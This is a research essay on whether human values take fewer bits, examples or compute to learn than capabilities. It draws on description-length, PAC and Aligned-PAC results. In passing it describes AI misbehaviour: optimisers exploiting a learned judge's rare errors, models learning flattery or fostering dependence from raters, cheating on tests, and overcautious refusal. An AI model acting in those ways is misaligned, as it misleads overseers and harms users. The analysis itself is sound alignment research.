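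Before any adaptation, the models scored between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent on GSM8K. The 4,358-bit program that raised Olmo3 32B's score to 72.2 per cent is 545 bytes long, about a paragraph of plain text. Most of that is the script itself, which takes roughly 2,800 to 3,700 bits for programs that use examples or prompts. That leaves about 80 to 190 bytes of information about mathematics.

Millidge remarks that values come "mostly for free" after pre-training, and the same is true of school mathematics and French translation. Finding a 500-byte program that made a pre-trained model's moral verdicts match people's would show that the model had already learned value concepts, but not that those concepts were simpler than skills, because at least one skill has a program of the same size.

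Which task looks simpler can also depend on the target score and the model. For Olmo3 32B, the description length of GSM8K rises about 275-fold as the target rises from 72.2 to 78.4 per cent. A value task with a description length of 100,000 bits would look much more complex than mathematics at the lower target and much simpler at the higher one. At the highest scores found, the description length of GSM8K is a fifth of IFEval's on Olmo3 7B, but thousands of times IFEval's on SmolLM3.

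Post-training, the stage in which developers turn a pre-trained model into an assistant, changes the required program length again. Vergara-Browne and colleagues repeated the measurements on the post-trained versions of SmolLM3 and Olmo3 7B and found that lengthening programs beyond about 10^4 bits made almost no difference to performance. For Olmo3 7B, the program length needed for top performance fell 500-fold on GSM8K and 2,500-fold on IFEval. The researchers warn that the post-training data for both models included training material for both tests, which could explain part of the fall. They added translation and a test of reasoning about sentences to check for this.

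The developers had moved information from the program into the weights, using about 150 gigabytes of post-training data for SmolLM3 and 180 for the Olmo3 family. Developers also train assistants to be polite and harmless, so a low bit count for values in a finished assistant might only reflect that training. To test whether pre-training supplies value concepts, researchers would have to start from the pre-trained version.

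### How loose the bounds can be

SmolLM3's figure of 5 × 10^10 bits is almost exactly the size of the whole network, which has 3 billion parameters at 16 bits each, so the best program found must have stored a complete retrained copy. But the retraining data compresses to about 3 × 10^7 bits, so a program that stored the data and repeated the same training should rebuild the same network with over a thousand times fewer bits. If so, SmolLM3 needs at most a few times as many bits for mathematics as for IFEval, and the gap of several thousandfold is an artefact.

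An even smaller update appears in work by Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They kept a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model frozen and trained only 13 numbers, which control how much of certain fixed random changes to add to its layers. The 13 numbers take up 26 bytes. With them the model reached 91 per cent on GSM8K, from a baseline of 76. (Another table in the paper puts the untrained model at 88.2 per cent, which would make the gain much smaller.)

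The training method made a large difference. Morris and colleagues got this result with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each problem several times and receives a reward for correct answers. Supervised training on written solutions, with the same 13 numbers, reached only 83 per cent. Their explanation is that written solutions contain a lot of wording unrelated to correctness, which a small update can't store. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per attempt, but all of that information is about correctness.

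The 26 bytes do not measure all the information needed to learn mathematics. The Qwen model had already been through post-training, and Morris and colleagues mention evidence that the pre-training data for Qwen models may have included similar problems. Finding the 13 numbers also took about 90,000 attempts at problems, and the code that applies them would add further bits. Still, the experiment shows that a better search can lower an upper bound a great deal. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried to lower theirs by combining stored examples with a few trained parameters, and failed. They say it is unclear whether their curve was already close to the true one or whether this method was poor.

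Upper bounds on description length cannot by themselves prove that values are simpler than capabilities. If someone finds a 10,000-bit program for a value task, and the best known program for a skill takes a million bits, we know the value task needs at most 10,000 bits. But the skill may have a 5,000-bit program that nobody has found.

### Counting bits as a model learns

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) describes an earlier way to count bits that doesn't involve writing programs. It measures how clearly a network's internal activity encodes some property, such as whether a word is a noun. Researchers usually train a small classifier, called a probe, on that activity and report its accuracy. Voita and Titov instead count the bits needed to send the correct labels to someone who can already see the activity.

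In the "online" version, the sender transmits a small first block of labels uncompressed. The sender and receiver each train the same probe on that block, and the sender uses the probe's predictions to compress the next block. They then retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until all the labels are sent. If the property is easy to read, the probe soon predicts well and the remaining labels take few bits to send.

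The test case was part-of-speech tagging, with 45 tags and about 950,000 words. The comparison task gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which a probe can only memorise. On the lowest layer of the network, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3 per cent) than on the real ones (93.7 per cent), which suggests that the network encoded the random tags more clearly. But the real tags had the shorter code, at 173,000 bits compared with 302,000 for the random ones. Comparing a probe for moral verdicts with a probe for correct proofs on accuracy alone can be misleading in a similar way.

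The code length depends on the size of the dataset, however, because even a well-trained probe pays a little for each new label. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, subtract that running cost:

EDL = (bits to send the n training labels while learning) − n × (average bits per new label after learning)

Suppose a model is learning to answer yes or no. The first 10 labels take 1 bit each to encode, then the model learns the pattern and the other 90 take 0.1 bits each, for a total of 19 bits. The trained model would need 10 bits to encode 100 new labels, so the excess description length (EDL) is 19 − 10 = 9 bits. With 200 labels, the training total rises to 29 bits and the trained model would need 20 bits for 200 new ones, so the EDL is still 9. If the labels were coin tosses, 100 labels would take 100 bits both during training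 and afterwards, and the EDL would be zero because the model could learn nothing that applies to new labels. Unlike task complexity, EDL can be computed exactly from training records and a test set, but it measures only the information absorbed with one training method and sets no limit on how much another might need.

*Bits That Count* applies the measure both to fine-tuning that elicits an ability the model already has and to fine-tuning that teaches a new one. Eliciting takes orders of magnitude less information, sometimes only a few bits from a single example. The abilities that took little information to elicit covered very different subjects, from arithmetic to reading comprehension and instruction following. Values would probably also take little information to elicit if pre-training had already taught the concepts, as would any skill that pre-training had taught.

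### What a value task would need

Vergara-Browne and colleagues do not test any task about human values. The closest in name is IFEval, which tests instruction following, part of what people want from an assistant. But its instructions, such as avoiding commas or writing only in lowercase, have little to do with telling right from wrong, and a model can follow them while obeying a harmful request. A version of Olmo3 7B with random weights could reach 26.6 per cent on IFEval, against 1.1 per cent on GSM8K, presumably because gibberish sometimes breaks no rule. Like GSM8K, IFEval also tests whether a model can produce a correct response, whereas the claim that models learn value concepts as a by-product of other learning is about their ability to judge.

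A task for judging values would need described situations or plans as inputs, verdicts as outputs, and a distribution that specifies whether the plans are everyday ones or the strange ones a powerful system might propose. The hardest part is the scoring function. GSM8K has an answer key, and a short script can check IFEval's rules, but a value task has to grade verdicts against somebody's judgement, and people disagree. A program that gives one verdict per case cannot agree with all of them, so the highest possible score is below 100 per cent.

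*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) measures how much knowing who is judging helps a language model predict individual people's ratings of things like toxic messages and political opinions. The model sometimes saw a person's earlier ratings, and sometimes only a short written profile of their values that another model had inferred from those ratings. On the four large datasets, the profiles kept more than 70 per cent of the usable information in the earlier ratings. Sorting people into two groups kept 51 per cent for American political opinions, but grouping worked much less well for moral judgements. So an individual's deviation from the average may be fairly short to describe, though how short depends on the subject.

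The nearest thing to a value task in this form is the problem that Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) set in *Inverse Constitutional AI*. Given pairs of answers and a record of which one people preferred, they look for at most n written principles that help a language model reproduce the choices:

maximise agreement(people's choices, model's choices given c), with at most n principles in c

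This measures the best score at a fixed length, whereas task complexity is the shortest length that reaches a fixed score. The principles added almost nothing on ordinary human preferences, because the models already agreed strongly with people. The models were finished assistants that had probably learned very similar preferences in post-training, so the result is only weak evidence that pre-training alone teaches value concepts.

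Findeis and colleagues then reversed all the preferences, so that the worse answer counted as correct. GPT-4o agreed with 27 per cent of the reversed choices without principles, and with 66 per cent when given principles drawn from 65 examples. A shorter program should do better, since running the model without principles and reversing its choices would give agreement of about 73 per cent. Evidently, when a model already has value concepts, many preferences other than ours also have short descriptions, including bad ones and even the exact opposite of ours.

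The shortest description tried so far is a single sentence. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) had a pre-trained model compare pairs of answers using a principle close to "do what's best for humanity". They trained a preference model on its choices and used that model as the reward for training an assistant. Crowdworkers judged this assistant almost as harmless as one whose training had targeted specific harms. Longer descriptions did better here too. Longer lists of principles gave finer control, and a preference model trained on principles for five particular traits, such as a stated desire for power, was slightly better at discouraging those traits.

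Written as plain text, the sentence takes a little over 200 bits. It works only because the model has already learned a meaning for "best for humanity" from its training data. The 200 bits select that meaning, which may or may not be what the developers meant. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that relying on the training data may favour whichever perspectives it represents best, in ways that are hard to notice before release.

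### Fragility as the shape of a curve

Yudkowsky's fragility claim, that a nearly complete description of values may achieve nothing, is easier to test as a claim about how score changes with description length. The score would stay near zero until the description was almost complete and then jump. The measured curves for skills do not have this shape. With 4,358 bits, Olmo3 32B scores within a few points on GSM8K of what it reaches with hundreds of times more information. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports a similar pattern across many tasks. Training 10 to 100 parameters can close up to half the gap between a pre-trained model and a fully fine-tuned one, training thousands to tens of thousands closes 95 per cent of it, and a smooth S-shaped curve fits the results.

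These curves do not refute Yudkowsky, because they use average scores and his claim is about optimisation. Suppose a judge rates a million plans and makes one mistake, giving a terrible plan the highest rating of all. Its average score is 99.9999 per cent. An agent that searches the whole million for the judge's favourite will choose the terrible plan every time. To test fragility, the scoring function would have to grade the plan that wins the search:

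score(P) = true value of the plan that P rates highest

A short description of values could do very well on the average and fail completely on this score. Nobody has plotted such a curve for human values. That would require people to judge the plans that a powerful search finds, and these may be nothing like the cases for which human judgements exist.

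## Sample complexity: how many examples are needed

A longer description leaves a learner with more candidates to rule out, so description length affects how many examples the learner needs. The standard theory of learning from examples, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, makes this exact. It is called "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning. "Approximately" means that the learned rule may give wrong answers on a small share of new cases, up to a limit ε. "Probably" means that the rule may exceed this limit with a small probability, at most δ, because the examples happened to be unrepresentative. Sample complexity is the number of examples that suffices to meet both conditions, provided that the examples and the later cases come from the same distribution.

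### From bits to examples

Suppose a b-bit program specifies the correct rule, which makes it one of at most 2^b candidates. The learner sees m cases with correct verdicts and picks any candidate that agrees with all of them. A candidate with an error above ε agrees with one random case with a probability below 1 − ε, and with all m cases with a probability below e^(−εm). There are at most 2^b such candidates, so the chance that even one of them survives is below 2^b × e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ and solving for m gives

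m = (1/ε)(b ln 2 + ln(1/δ))

The failure probability δ hardly matters because it enters through a logarithm. Dividing δ by 100 adds only 4.6 to the bracket, while 1,000 bits of description contribute 693. The error matters much more because the whole bracket is divided by it. The table uses invented description lengths and sets δ at 0.05.

| Target | Bits (b) | Error (ε) | Examples that suffice (m) |
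|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | 10,000 | 0.05 | about 139,000 |
| Value rule | 1,000 | 0.05 | about 14,000 |
| Value rule | 1,000 | 0.001 | about 696,000 |

The value rule's description is ten times shorter than the skill's, so at the same error rate it needs a tenth as many examples. But if the skill may fail one time in 20 and the value rule only one time in 1,000, the value rule needs five times as many examples as the skill. They need the same number when the value rule may fail about one time in 200.

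The formula gives a sufficient number of examples, but a learner may need far fewer. Suppose every plan has a known risk score, and the correct rule approves plans below a cut-off that takes 1,000 bits to write out. A learner can set its own cut-off at the riskiest plan it has seen approved. Its error exceeds ε only if no example fell in the strip of probability ε just below the true cut-off, so (1/ε) ln(1/δ) examples are enough. With ε = 0.001, that is about 3,000 examples, compared with 696,000 from the formula.

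At the other extreme, the 1,000 bits might record 1,000 unrelated verdicts, one for each kind of case. No verdict then helps the learner guess another, and in the worst case the learner needs on the order of b/ε examples. Yudkowsky's view of values as many independent facts puts them near this extreme. The formula gives only upper bounds, so when it is used to compare a value rule with a skill, the one with the higher bound could actually need fewer examples.

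The formula also requires that some candidate agrees with every verdict, and none can where people disagree. The learner then has to estimate each candidate's error and choose a low one, which takes more data. For the estimates to fall within ε of the truth for all the candidates at once, it is enough to have

m = (1/(2ε²))(b ln 2 + ln(2/δ))

For the 1,000-bit value rule with ε at 0.001, that comes to about 348 million examples, some 2,500 times the figure for the skill.

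### Whether values need the smaller error

The reversal in the table depends on demanding far more accuracy from values than from skills. Yudkowsky and Soares give one reason to do so when they deny that an AI that acts nicely 95 per cent of the time is 95 per cent nice. Another reason is that even rare errors become likely over many decisions. A judge with an error of 0.001 that reviews 1,000 plans a day will make at least one mistake on about 63 per cent of days, and if any one of those mistakes could be irreversible, 0.001 is too loose. But ε counts a wrong verdict on a rude email the same as one on an engineered virus. Someone who only needs to avoid mistakes like the one about the virus can accept a high error on everyday cases.

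Skills can also require low error rates. A worker who gets each step right 95 per cent of the time, and never notices a mistake, will finish a 100-step task about 0.6 per cent of the time. Finishing half the time requires an error rate of about 0.007 per step. At that rate, the 10,000-bit skill needs about a million examples, more than the value rule needs at an error rate of 0.001.

Skilled workers do notice mistakes, however, and this is the best argument for treating capabilities and values differently. In *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, a writer at the AI company Goodfire imagines a model that has learned, from a quirk in its training data, to believe that answers to logarithm problems nearly always start with a 2. When it eventually uses a wrong logarithm to model a suspension bridge in a storm, the result makes no sense, and the model can trace the error and correct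 it. Training could also teach a model to be nice and to make people psychologically dependent on it. If the model notices the second desire, no failed calculation shows that the desire is wrong, so the model will judge it by the desires it already has.

If that is right, a skill can start with an error of 0.05 and improve with use, while a flaw in a system's goals stays until someone outside the system finds it. The argument is about adopting values and is weaker for judging, because a system whose goal is to find out what people think can query them and correct its verdicts.

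### Treating uncertain cases as bad

Millidge's rule that a judge in doubt should assume the worst would lower the accuracy the judge needs, because its mistakes would be false alarms instead of missed dangers.

In the strictest version, the learner keeps every candidate rule that agrees with the examples and approves a plan only if all of those rules approve it. If the examples are labeled correctly and the candidates include the correct rule, the learner never discards that rule, so it never approves a bad plan, however few examples it has seen and however strange the plan is. Unlike the PAC guarantee, this holds even when new plans come from a different distribution than the examples.

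This caution makes the judge reject some good plans, and how many depends on the shape of the rule. In the cut-off example, after about 3,000 examples, the judge will very probably reject no more than one good plan in every 1,000 plans it reviews. But suppose that exactly one plan in a list of 2^20, about a million, is disastrous. Identifying that plan takes only 20 bits, and the formula gives about 17,000 examples with ε at 0.001. A judge that has seen 17,000 harmless plans knows only that those plans are harmless, so it has to reject the rest, which is over 98 per cent of the list. A rule can therefore be short, and easy to learn on average, and still make a cautious judge reject nearly all the good plans.

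Real networks produce a confidence score instead of keeping a list of surviving candidates. A network can be confident and wrong about a plan unlike any in its training, and in that case the rule of assuming the worst is never applied. Rejecting a plan also has to be safe. If a hospital system refuses every treatment it is unsure about, some patients will die of their illnesses.

Caution gives this advantage for skills as well as values, but it helps much more with judging than with producing. A proof-checker, for example, can reject every step it cannot follow, which loses some correct proofs but lets no false ones through. A system that has to write the proof gains nothing by declining.

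How much a learner loses by being cautious also depends on what it already treats as similar. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) gives the example of a robot that is penalized for stealing candy. Its owner wants it to infer that other harmful acts are also bad, without trying each one. In the paper's experiment, a learning program made 1,000 choices, each from ten actions drawn at random from a set of 50 written descriptions. After each choice, it received a noisy score based on how moral people had rated that action. The program's measure of similarity between actions came from a language model and stayed fixed. Programs whose measure was closer to people's learned the scores faster and took fewer harmful actions while learning. Wynn and colleagues call human-like representations helpful for this but not sufficient.

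### Which examples count

A developer who starts from a pre-trained model may need very few new examples. The best-known case is *LIMA* (2023), which introduced the superficial alignment hypothesis. It used 1,000 prompts and responses, some from question-and-answer forums and some written by hand. The prompts were varied, but the responses all had the style of a helpful assistant. Fine-tuning on this set produced a model that followed instructions well. In 2025, the s1 and LIMO projects reported similar results in mathematical reasoning with 1,000 and 817 worked solutions, though both began with models that had already been through post-training. Small sets have therefore worked for both assistant style and mathematics, so a small fine-tuning set is not evidence that values are simpler to learn than capabilities.

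Such small sets do not exhaust what training can add. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned models with fewer than 10 billion parameters on increasing numbers of examples and found that performance P grew with the number of examples D as a power law:

P ∝ D^(1/b)

Under a power law, each tenfold increase in data multiplies the score by the same factor. If the exponent 1/b were 0.1 (b here is a fitted constant, not a number of bits), ten times the data would raise a score of 40 to about 50, and another tenfold increase would raise it to about 63. On mathematics and reasoning, a handful of examples changed the models' style but left a lot of room for better performance. The number of examples needed therefore depends on the target score, as the number of bits did.

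The number of examples needed also depends on who does the scoring. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* compares a model fine-tuned on LIMA's 1,000 examples with one fine-tuned on 1,000 examples of the task being tested, such as school mathematics. The task-trained model was more accurate, but GPT-4o more often preferred the LIMA model's answers to the mathematics problems, even though many of them were wrong. A developer who measured alignment by such preferences would conclude that 1,000 examples of good style were enough, but would have measured how quickly a model learns to write answers the judge prefers.

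The totals are much larger when pre-training is counted. Suppose the pre-training text has 10 trillion words and the fine-tuning set has 1,000 examples of 500 words each, or half a million words. Even if only one in 10,000 words of the pre-training text related to right and wrong, that would be a billion words, 2,000 times the size of the fine-tuning set. Comparing 1,000 examples for values with 139,000 for a skill would therefore leave out nearly everything the model had read about either.

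Nobody can divide the pre-training text fairly between values and skills, since a model can learn something about both from a novel about a dishonest engineer. The PAC formula also does not apply to this text, because novels and forum posts are not labeled with correct verdicts, and the situations they describe are not a random sample of those an AI will meet.

More text on the right subject may not solve that problem. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, researchers gave a model extra training on documents meant to instil good conduct. Its behaviour changed on tests close to those documents. On more realistic tests, where it chatted with users or carried out tasks, its scores did not differ substantially from those of a version trained on misaligned documents. The researchers call this an early negative result, and other kinds of document might do better. Still,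 many good examples failed to help here because the realistic tests involved a different mix of situations.

### Counting requirements as well as examples

Unlike a single skill, values also cover many kinds of case. In *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO*, Im and Li (2024) analysed direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. They proved that, under certain conditions, the trained model will recognise the better answer in new pairs with high probability. These conditions depend on the number of "preference concepts" in the data, such as personality traits and political views. With more examples per concept, the model needs less training time to reach a given error. So whether 10,000 pairs are enough depends partly on how many concepts they cover.

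Ordinary PAC theory covers how well a model does on new cases scored by the same test, but not whether that test measures what people want. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) addresses this question with a theory called Aligned-PAC learning. Its example is a self-driving car that learns by predicting what human drivers do. Model A predicts slightly better where in a wide lane a person would drive, while model B is better at avoiding rare hazards. Because hazards are rare, A can have the better average score and still be catastrophically worse at driving safely.

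Their remedy is to break the intention into many requirements, which they call proxies. Each has its own way of scoring mistakes, mix of cases and limit on the average loss. One might score resemblance to human driving on ordinary roads, and another collisions in hazardous situations. A model gets no credit for doing better than a limit, so excellent lane-keeping cannot make up for hitting pedestrians.

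The developer draws n requirements at random from a large population, then draws m examples in total from the mixes of cases for those requirements. Sample complexity is the number of examples, m, that suffices, and proxy complexity is the number of requirements, n, that suffices. With more examples, the learner learns more about the requirements already drawn, but only drawing more requirements exposes it to the others. For example, a driving model could see a million hours of lane-keeping and learn nothing about school buses.

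For a precisely stated theorem, one requirement is enough, because a sound proof-checker tests exactly what the developer wants. This gives mathematics an advantage over ethics that neither description length nor the total number of examples captures. But only skills with a reliable checker have this advantage. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua think the requirements for driving, for example, are hard to state in full. They also describe code that passes every supplied test and still contains a bug.

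Their firmest results concern checking a finished model. For each requirement, take the amount by which the model's average loss exceeds the limit, or zero if it stays within the limit, and square it. The average over all requirements in the population, minus the average over the training requirements, is the "mis-alignment gap". A large gap means that success in training overstates success elsewhere. Their Theorem 1 gives a number of fresh requirements N, and a number of examples k for each, that suffice to estimate the gap to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ:

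N = 8 ln(4/δ)/ε², k = 1/ε (both rounded up)

With ε at 0.1 and δ at 0.05, N is 3,506 and k is 10. The evaluator tests the model on 3,506 fresh requirements and then on 3,506 random picks from the training requirements, with ten new examples for each. The two estimates together use 70,120 examples.

An ε of 0.1 is coarse because the measure squares the violations. Suppose each requirement allows an average loss of 0.05, and the model meets every training requirement but has a loss of 0.35 on every unseen one. The squared excess is 0.3² = 0.09, so a margin of 0.1 might not be enough to distinguish this model from a perfect one. Lowering ε to 0.01 raises the numbers needed to about 350,000 fresh requirements and 70 million examples.

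Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also describe a method whose total number of examples grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε³. It checks most requirements with very few examples and a few requirements with larger samples, which correct the bias from the small ones. They prove that no method can do better than 1/ε² in general. For practical sizes, though, the simple method needs fewer examples. With the constants in their proof, the improved method would use about 4 million examples at an ε of 0.1, and it does better than the simple one only when ε is below roughly 0.0015.

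A pass-or-fail check needs far fewer examples. If a model passes on 60 randomly chosen requirements, tested with 35 examples each (2,100 in total), the evaluator can be 95 per cent confident that it breaks no more than a tenth of the requirements by more than 0.1. A good model may still fail by chance.

None of these numbers measures how many requirements a model must be trained on before it will satisfy unseen ones, which Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call the principal open question. For a finite set of candidates, the argument behind the PAC formula still works with requirements in place of examples, if the developer knows the model's exact average loss on each requirement. Suppose a developer chooses among 10,000-bit updates to a fixed model and finds one that meets about 69,000 random requirements. The developer can then be 95 per cent confident that it breaks no more than a tenth of the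 rest. For a whole network of 3 billion parameters at 16 bits each, the same guarantee would take about 330 billion requirements, which is too many to be useful.

Every figure also depends on which requirements people have written. If they include thousands of variations on "be polite" but nothing about consent, a model can pass every check and still be dangerous. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI could write requirements and look for missing ones, but warn that it might share blind spots with the model it tests.

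### How much people have to communicate

Requirements come from people, and people do not start out in agreement. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, asks how many bits they and their AI systems must exchange to reach agreement. There are N agents, some human and some artificial, and M objectives. The agents exchange messages until their estimates for every objective agree to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. Nayebi constructs cases in which any method of doing this needs at least the order of

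M N² log(1/ε) bits

The proof fixes only the order of magnitude, so the formula has an unknown constant in front. If that constant is 1, then 1,000 agents, 100 objectives and an ε of 0.01 require about 660 million bits. Doubling the objectives doubles this figure, and doubling the agents quadruples it. Reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 only doubles it, a much smaller increase than in the PAC formula.

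*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, the later version of Nayebi's work, concludes that once M or N is large enough, no amount of computing power or rationality can remove the need for this communication. This limit applies to any method, whereas the PAC formula only gives a number of examples that suffices. But the limit holds for cases built to be hard, and people who already share most of their values may need to exchange far fewer bits. It also isn't specific to values, since the objectives can be anything the agents might estimate differently, including whether a bridge design is sound.

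In online discussion of the result, a defender of the bound argued that pre-training does not avoid this requirement. On this view, if a short instruction can point a model at human values, pre-training has already supplied the information needed to settle the same ambiguities. One reply was that pre-training text contains around 10^15 bits, so some bits are much easier to obtain than others. The 660 million bits are a tiny fraction of that total, but they have to be the right bits, and old text cannot supply what 1,000 particular people would say about a decision nobody has faced.

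### When more examples do not help

*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, by a writer at Goodfire, suggests that the number of examples may not be the problem at all. It argues that training rewards something slightly different from what the trainers want, and that further examples teach the model that other thing more accurately. It treats this as a main obstacle, rather than overfitting or the model misunderstanding what its trainers want.

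In the PAC formula, the learner finds a rule that matches the verdicts it receives. If raters prefer a flattering answer to an honest one in 2 per cent of cases, more data brings the learner closer to the raters' rule. It can match the raters perfectly and still depart from honesty in 2 per cent of cases, and no number of examples will bring that error down to 0.001. Making the learner cautious when it is uncertain does not help, because it is not uncertain about these cases. A further problem arises when the verdicts are all correct but fit some other goal equally well.

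The same writer argues that skills suffer less from bad data because, much as Soares said, nearly any training makes a model more capable. A developer who accidentally loads Spanish Wikipedia instead of weather records still teaches the model something useful. Even a model that cheats on its tests gets practice at being clever. Good values, however, may lower the training score. The writer imagines a model with human-like empathy that loses out to one that simply solves ten million calculus problems, because it spends some of its effort wondering whether they are the best use of its time. If so, almost every example improves capability, but only those with carefully chosen rewards improve alignment.

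One reply in the same online debate is that needing fewer examples would still help, because people could check each one more carefully. At ten minutes each, 1,000 examples take about 170 hours to review, which a small team can do in a week or two. Reviewing 696,000 at the same pace would take one person about 58 years of full-time work.

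## Compute: how much calculation learning and judging take

The PAC formula assumes a learner that can always find a rule agreeing with its examples, and it leaves out how much calculation the search takes. A 1,000-bit rule is one of about 10^301 candidates, far more than any computer could try one by one. Compute measures this calculation, usually in FLOP (floating-point operations, a computer's basic arithmetic steps).

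"Compute" can mean three different quantities, and a comparison of values with skills has to use the same one for both. The developer uses training compute once, to set a system's parameters. Running compute is needed again for every answer. The third quantity, which complexity theory studies, is how fast either of these grows as the problem gets bigger. The imagined program that re-runs evolution until something like humanity appears is short and needs no training, but its running compute grows so fast that it would never finish.

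Developers can partly substitute training compute for the compute used to run a model. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord used test results from OpenAI's reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. He estimates that matching the gain from 100 times more running compute typically takes 10,000 times more reinforcement-learning compute. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, replies in *How persistent is the inference cost burden* that the data are thin and that this kind of training has probably become more efficient since. It adds that reinforcement learning can teach a model tasks it could not do with any amount of running compute.

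### A rule that is short but hard to find

The parity problem is the standard example of a task where the compute needed doesn't track the number of bits and examples needed. Each string has 100 bits, and its label is "even" if ten fixed positions hold an even number of 1s, and "odd" otherwise. The learner sees random strings with their labels and has to work out which ten positions matter.

There are about 1.7 × 10^13 ways to choose ten positions from 100, so specifying the right set takes about 44 bits, less than six characters of plain text. Identifying the right set also takes few examples. A wrong set agrees with the label of a random string exactly half the time, so each example rules out about half of the remaining wrong sets. After 49 examples, the chance that any wrong set still fits them all is below 5 per cent.

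The problem is hard because a learner with nine of the ten positions right predicts the labels no better than a coin toss, so its score doesn't show that it is close. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) considers learners that see only slightly noisy averages over many examples, a class that covers gradient descent with noise. To find k positions out of n, such a learner needs a number of queries that grows like n^k. Trying every set of positions would take about five hours here at a billion sets a second, but doubling both n and k would make that search impractical.

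| | 10 positions out of 100 | 20 positions out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Bits to name the right set | 44 | 90 |
| Examples that suffice (95% confidence) | 49 | 95 |
| Candidate sets | 1.7 × 10^13 | 1.6 × 10^27 |
| Time to try them all, at a billion a second | about 5 hours | about 51 billion years |
| Steps using linear algebra | about 1 million | about 8 million |

The last row belongs to a different learner. Let s₁ be 1 if the first position matters and 0 if it doesn't, and so on for the rest. Each labelled string then gives an equation in which the x's and y are known:

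s₁x₁ + s₂x₂ + … + s₁₀₀x₁₀₀ = y (counting only whether the sum is odd or even)

With 105 random strings, the equations very probably have a single solution. Gaussian elimination, which subtracts equations from one another until each unknown stands alone, finds it in roughly 100³ steps, which takes a fraction of a second. This learner uses about twice as many examples as the minimum and almost no compute. How hard parity is to learn therefore depends on the learner.

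Elimination also depends on correct labels. If one label in ten is wrong, a batch of 100 equations is entirely correct only about one time in 38,000, and the odds shrink exponentially as the strings get longer. Barak and colleagues report that researchers believe learning sparse parities from noisy labels takes on the order of n^k steps by any method, up to a constant factor in the exponent. Nobody has proved this, but several cryptographic schemes rely on it.

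Neural networks can solve small cases. Barak and colleagues trained many kinds of network on strings of up to 30 positions with up to four that mattered, and most found the answer within 100,000 steps on at least some runs. The error typically stayed flat for a long time and then dropped suddenly. No run succeeded unusually early in a million trials, so the networks were not finding the answer by lucky guessing. The gradient was building up a faint signal that did not appear in the error rate. On longer strings, the number of steps rose faster than expected from the small cases.

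I don't think there is much reason to expect ordinary moral judgement to look like this.

A learner that knows theft is wrong already does better than chance on moral questions, even if it knows nothing about promises, so gradient descent can make progress from partial knowledge. But this is a guess about how moral verdicts are structured, and a short description of values could not confirm it.

### Whether judging takes less calculation than producing

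Millidge's argument from proofs is brief, and it needs three premises to reach its conclusion:

1. Checking a proposed solution takes less calculation than finding one.
2. Judging whether a situation is good is a kind of checking, and bringing it about is a kind of finding.
3. What takes less calculation to do is also easier to learn, and holds up better in unfamiliar cases.

He states the first two and leaves the last implicit.

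Complexity theory bears on the first premise. Suppose a school has to fit 100 exams into ten slots so that no pupil has two at once. Checking a proposed timetable takes at most 4,950 comparisons between pairs of exams, but there are 10^100 possible timetables. A problem is in P if some method solves it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of its size, such as n² or n³. It is in NP if a proposed solution can be checked that quickly. Every problem in P is also in NP. Nearly all theorists believe that some NP problems are not in P, which would mean that finding a solution is sometimes fundamentally harder than checking one, but nobody has proved it. Searching for a proof of limited length is one of the hardest problems in NP, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

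Some related results have been proved. If a computer can only test candidates, and each failure tells it only that the candidate was wrong, finding the one right answer among N can take N tests, while checking it takes one. In any reasonably rich system of mathematics, a program can check a given proof, but no program can decide for every statement whether a proof exists. The conjecture covers the many problems between these two cases, where solutions have limited length and a clever method might exploit their structure.

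Even if the conjecture is true, it concerns the hardest cases as problems grow, and for particular tasks producing a good answer can be easier than judging one. A string of 100 zeros has even parity whichever ten positions matter, so anyone can produce one, but judging an arbitrary string requires knowing the ten positions. Similarly, a person can stay within the law for decades by doing what the neighbours do and still be a poor judge of an unusual contract.

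Approving a plan can also be harder than checking a proof. Suppose a plan's outcome depends on 50 things that might or might not happen, which gives about 10^15 combinations. One disastrous combination is enough to reject the plan, and anyone who finds it can show it to others. To approve the plan as safe, a judge has to rule out disaster in every combination, and theorists conjecture (again without proof) that claims that something never fails don't always have a short, quickly checkable proof. Judges can make approval somewhat easier by accepting only plans that come with a checkable safety argument, but they will then reject good plans that lack one.

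The second premise runs into the point that seeing what a plan would do is itself a capability. If a producer works by considering N candidate plans, the costs are roughly

cost(judging one plan) = cost(predicting its outcome) + cost(evaluating that outcome)

cost(producing a plan) = N × cost(judging one plan)

Judging therefore takes N times less computation, but this is true of both engineering and ethical plans, so the comparison has to stay within one row of the two-by-two table. Simple values also save less computation than they seem to. If predicting an outcome takes a million units of computation and evaluating it takes one, eliminating the evaluation would save only about a millionth of the total.

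Parity is a counterexample to the last premise. Once a judge knows the ten positions, a verdict takes only nine additions, but finding those positions may take an enormous search.

### Judges under optimisation

The comparison with proof-checking fails most clearly when a system optimises against its judge. A sound proof-checker never accepts an invalid proof, however many candidates a program generates, but a long enough search will find a learned judge's mistakes, as with the judge that misrated one plan in a million.

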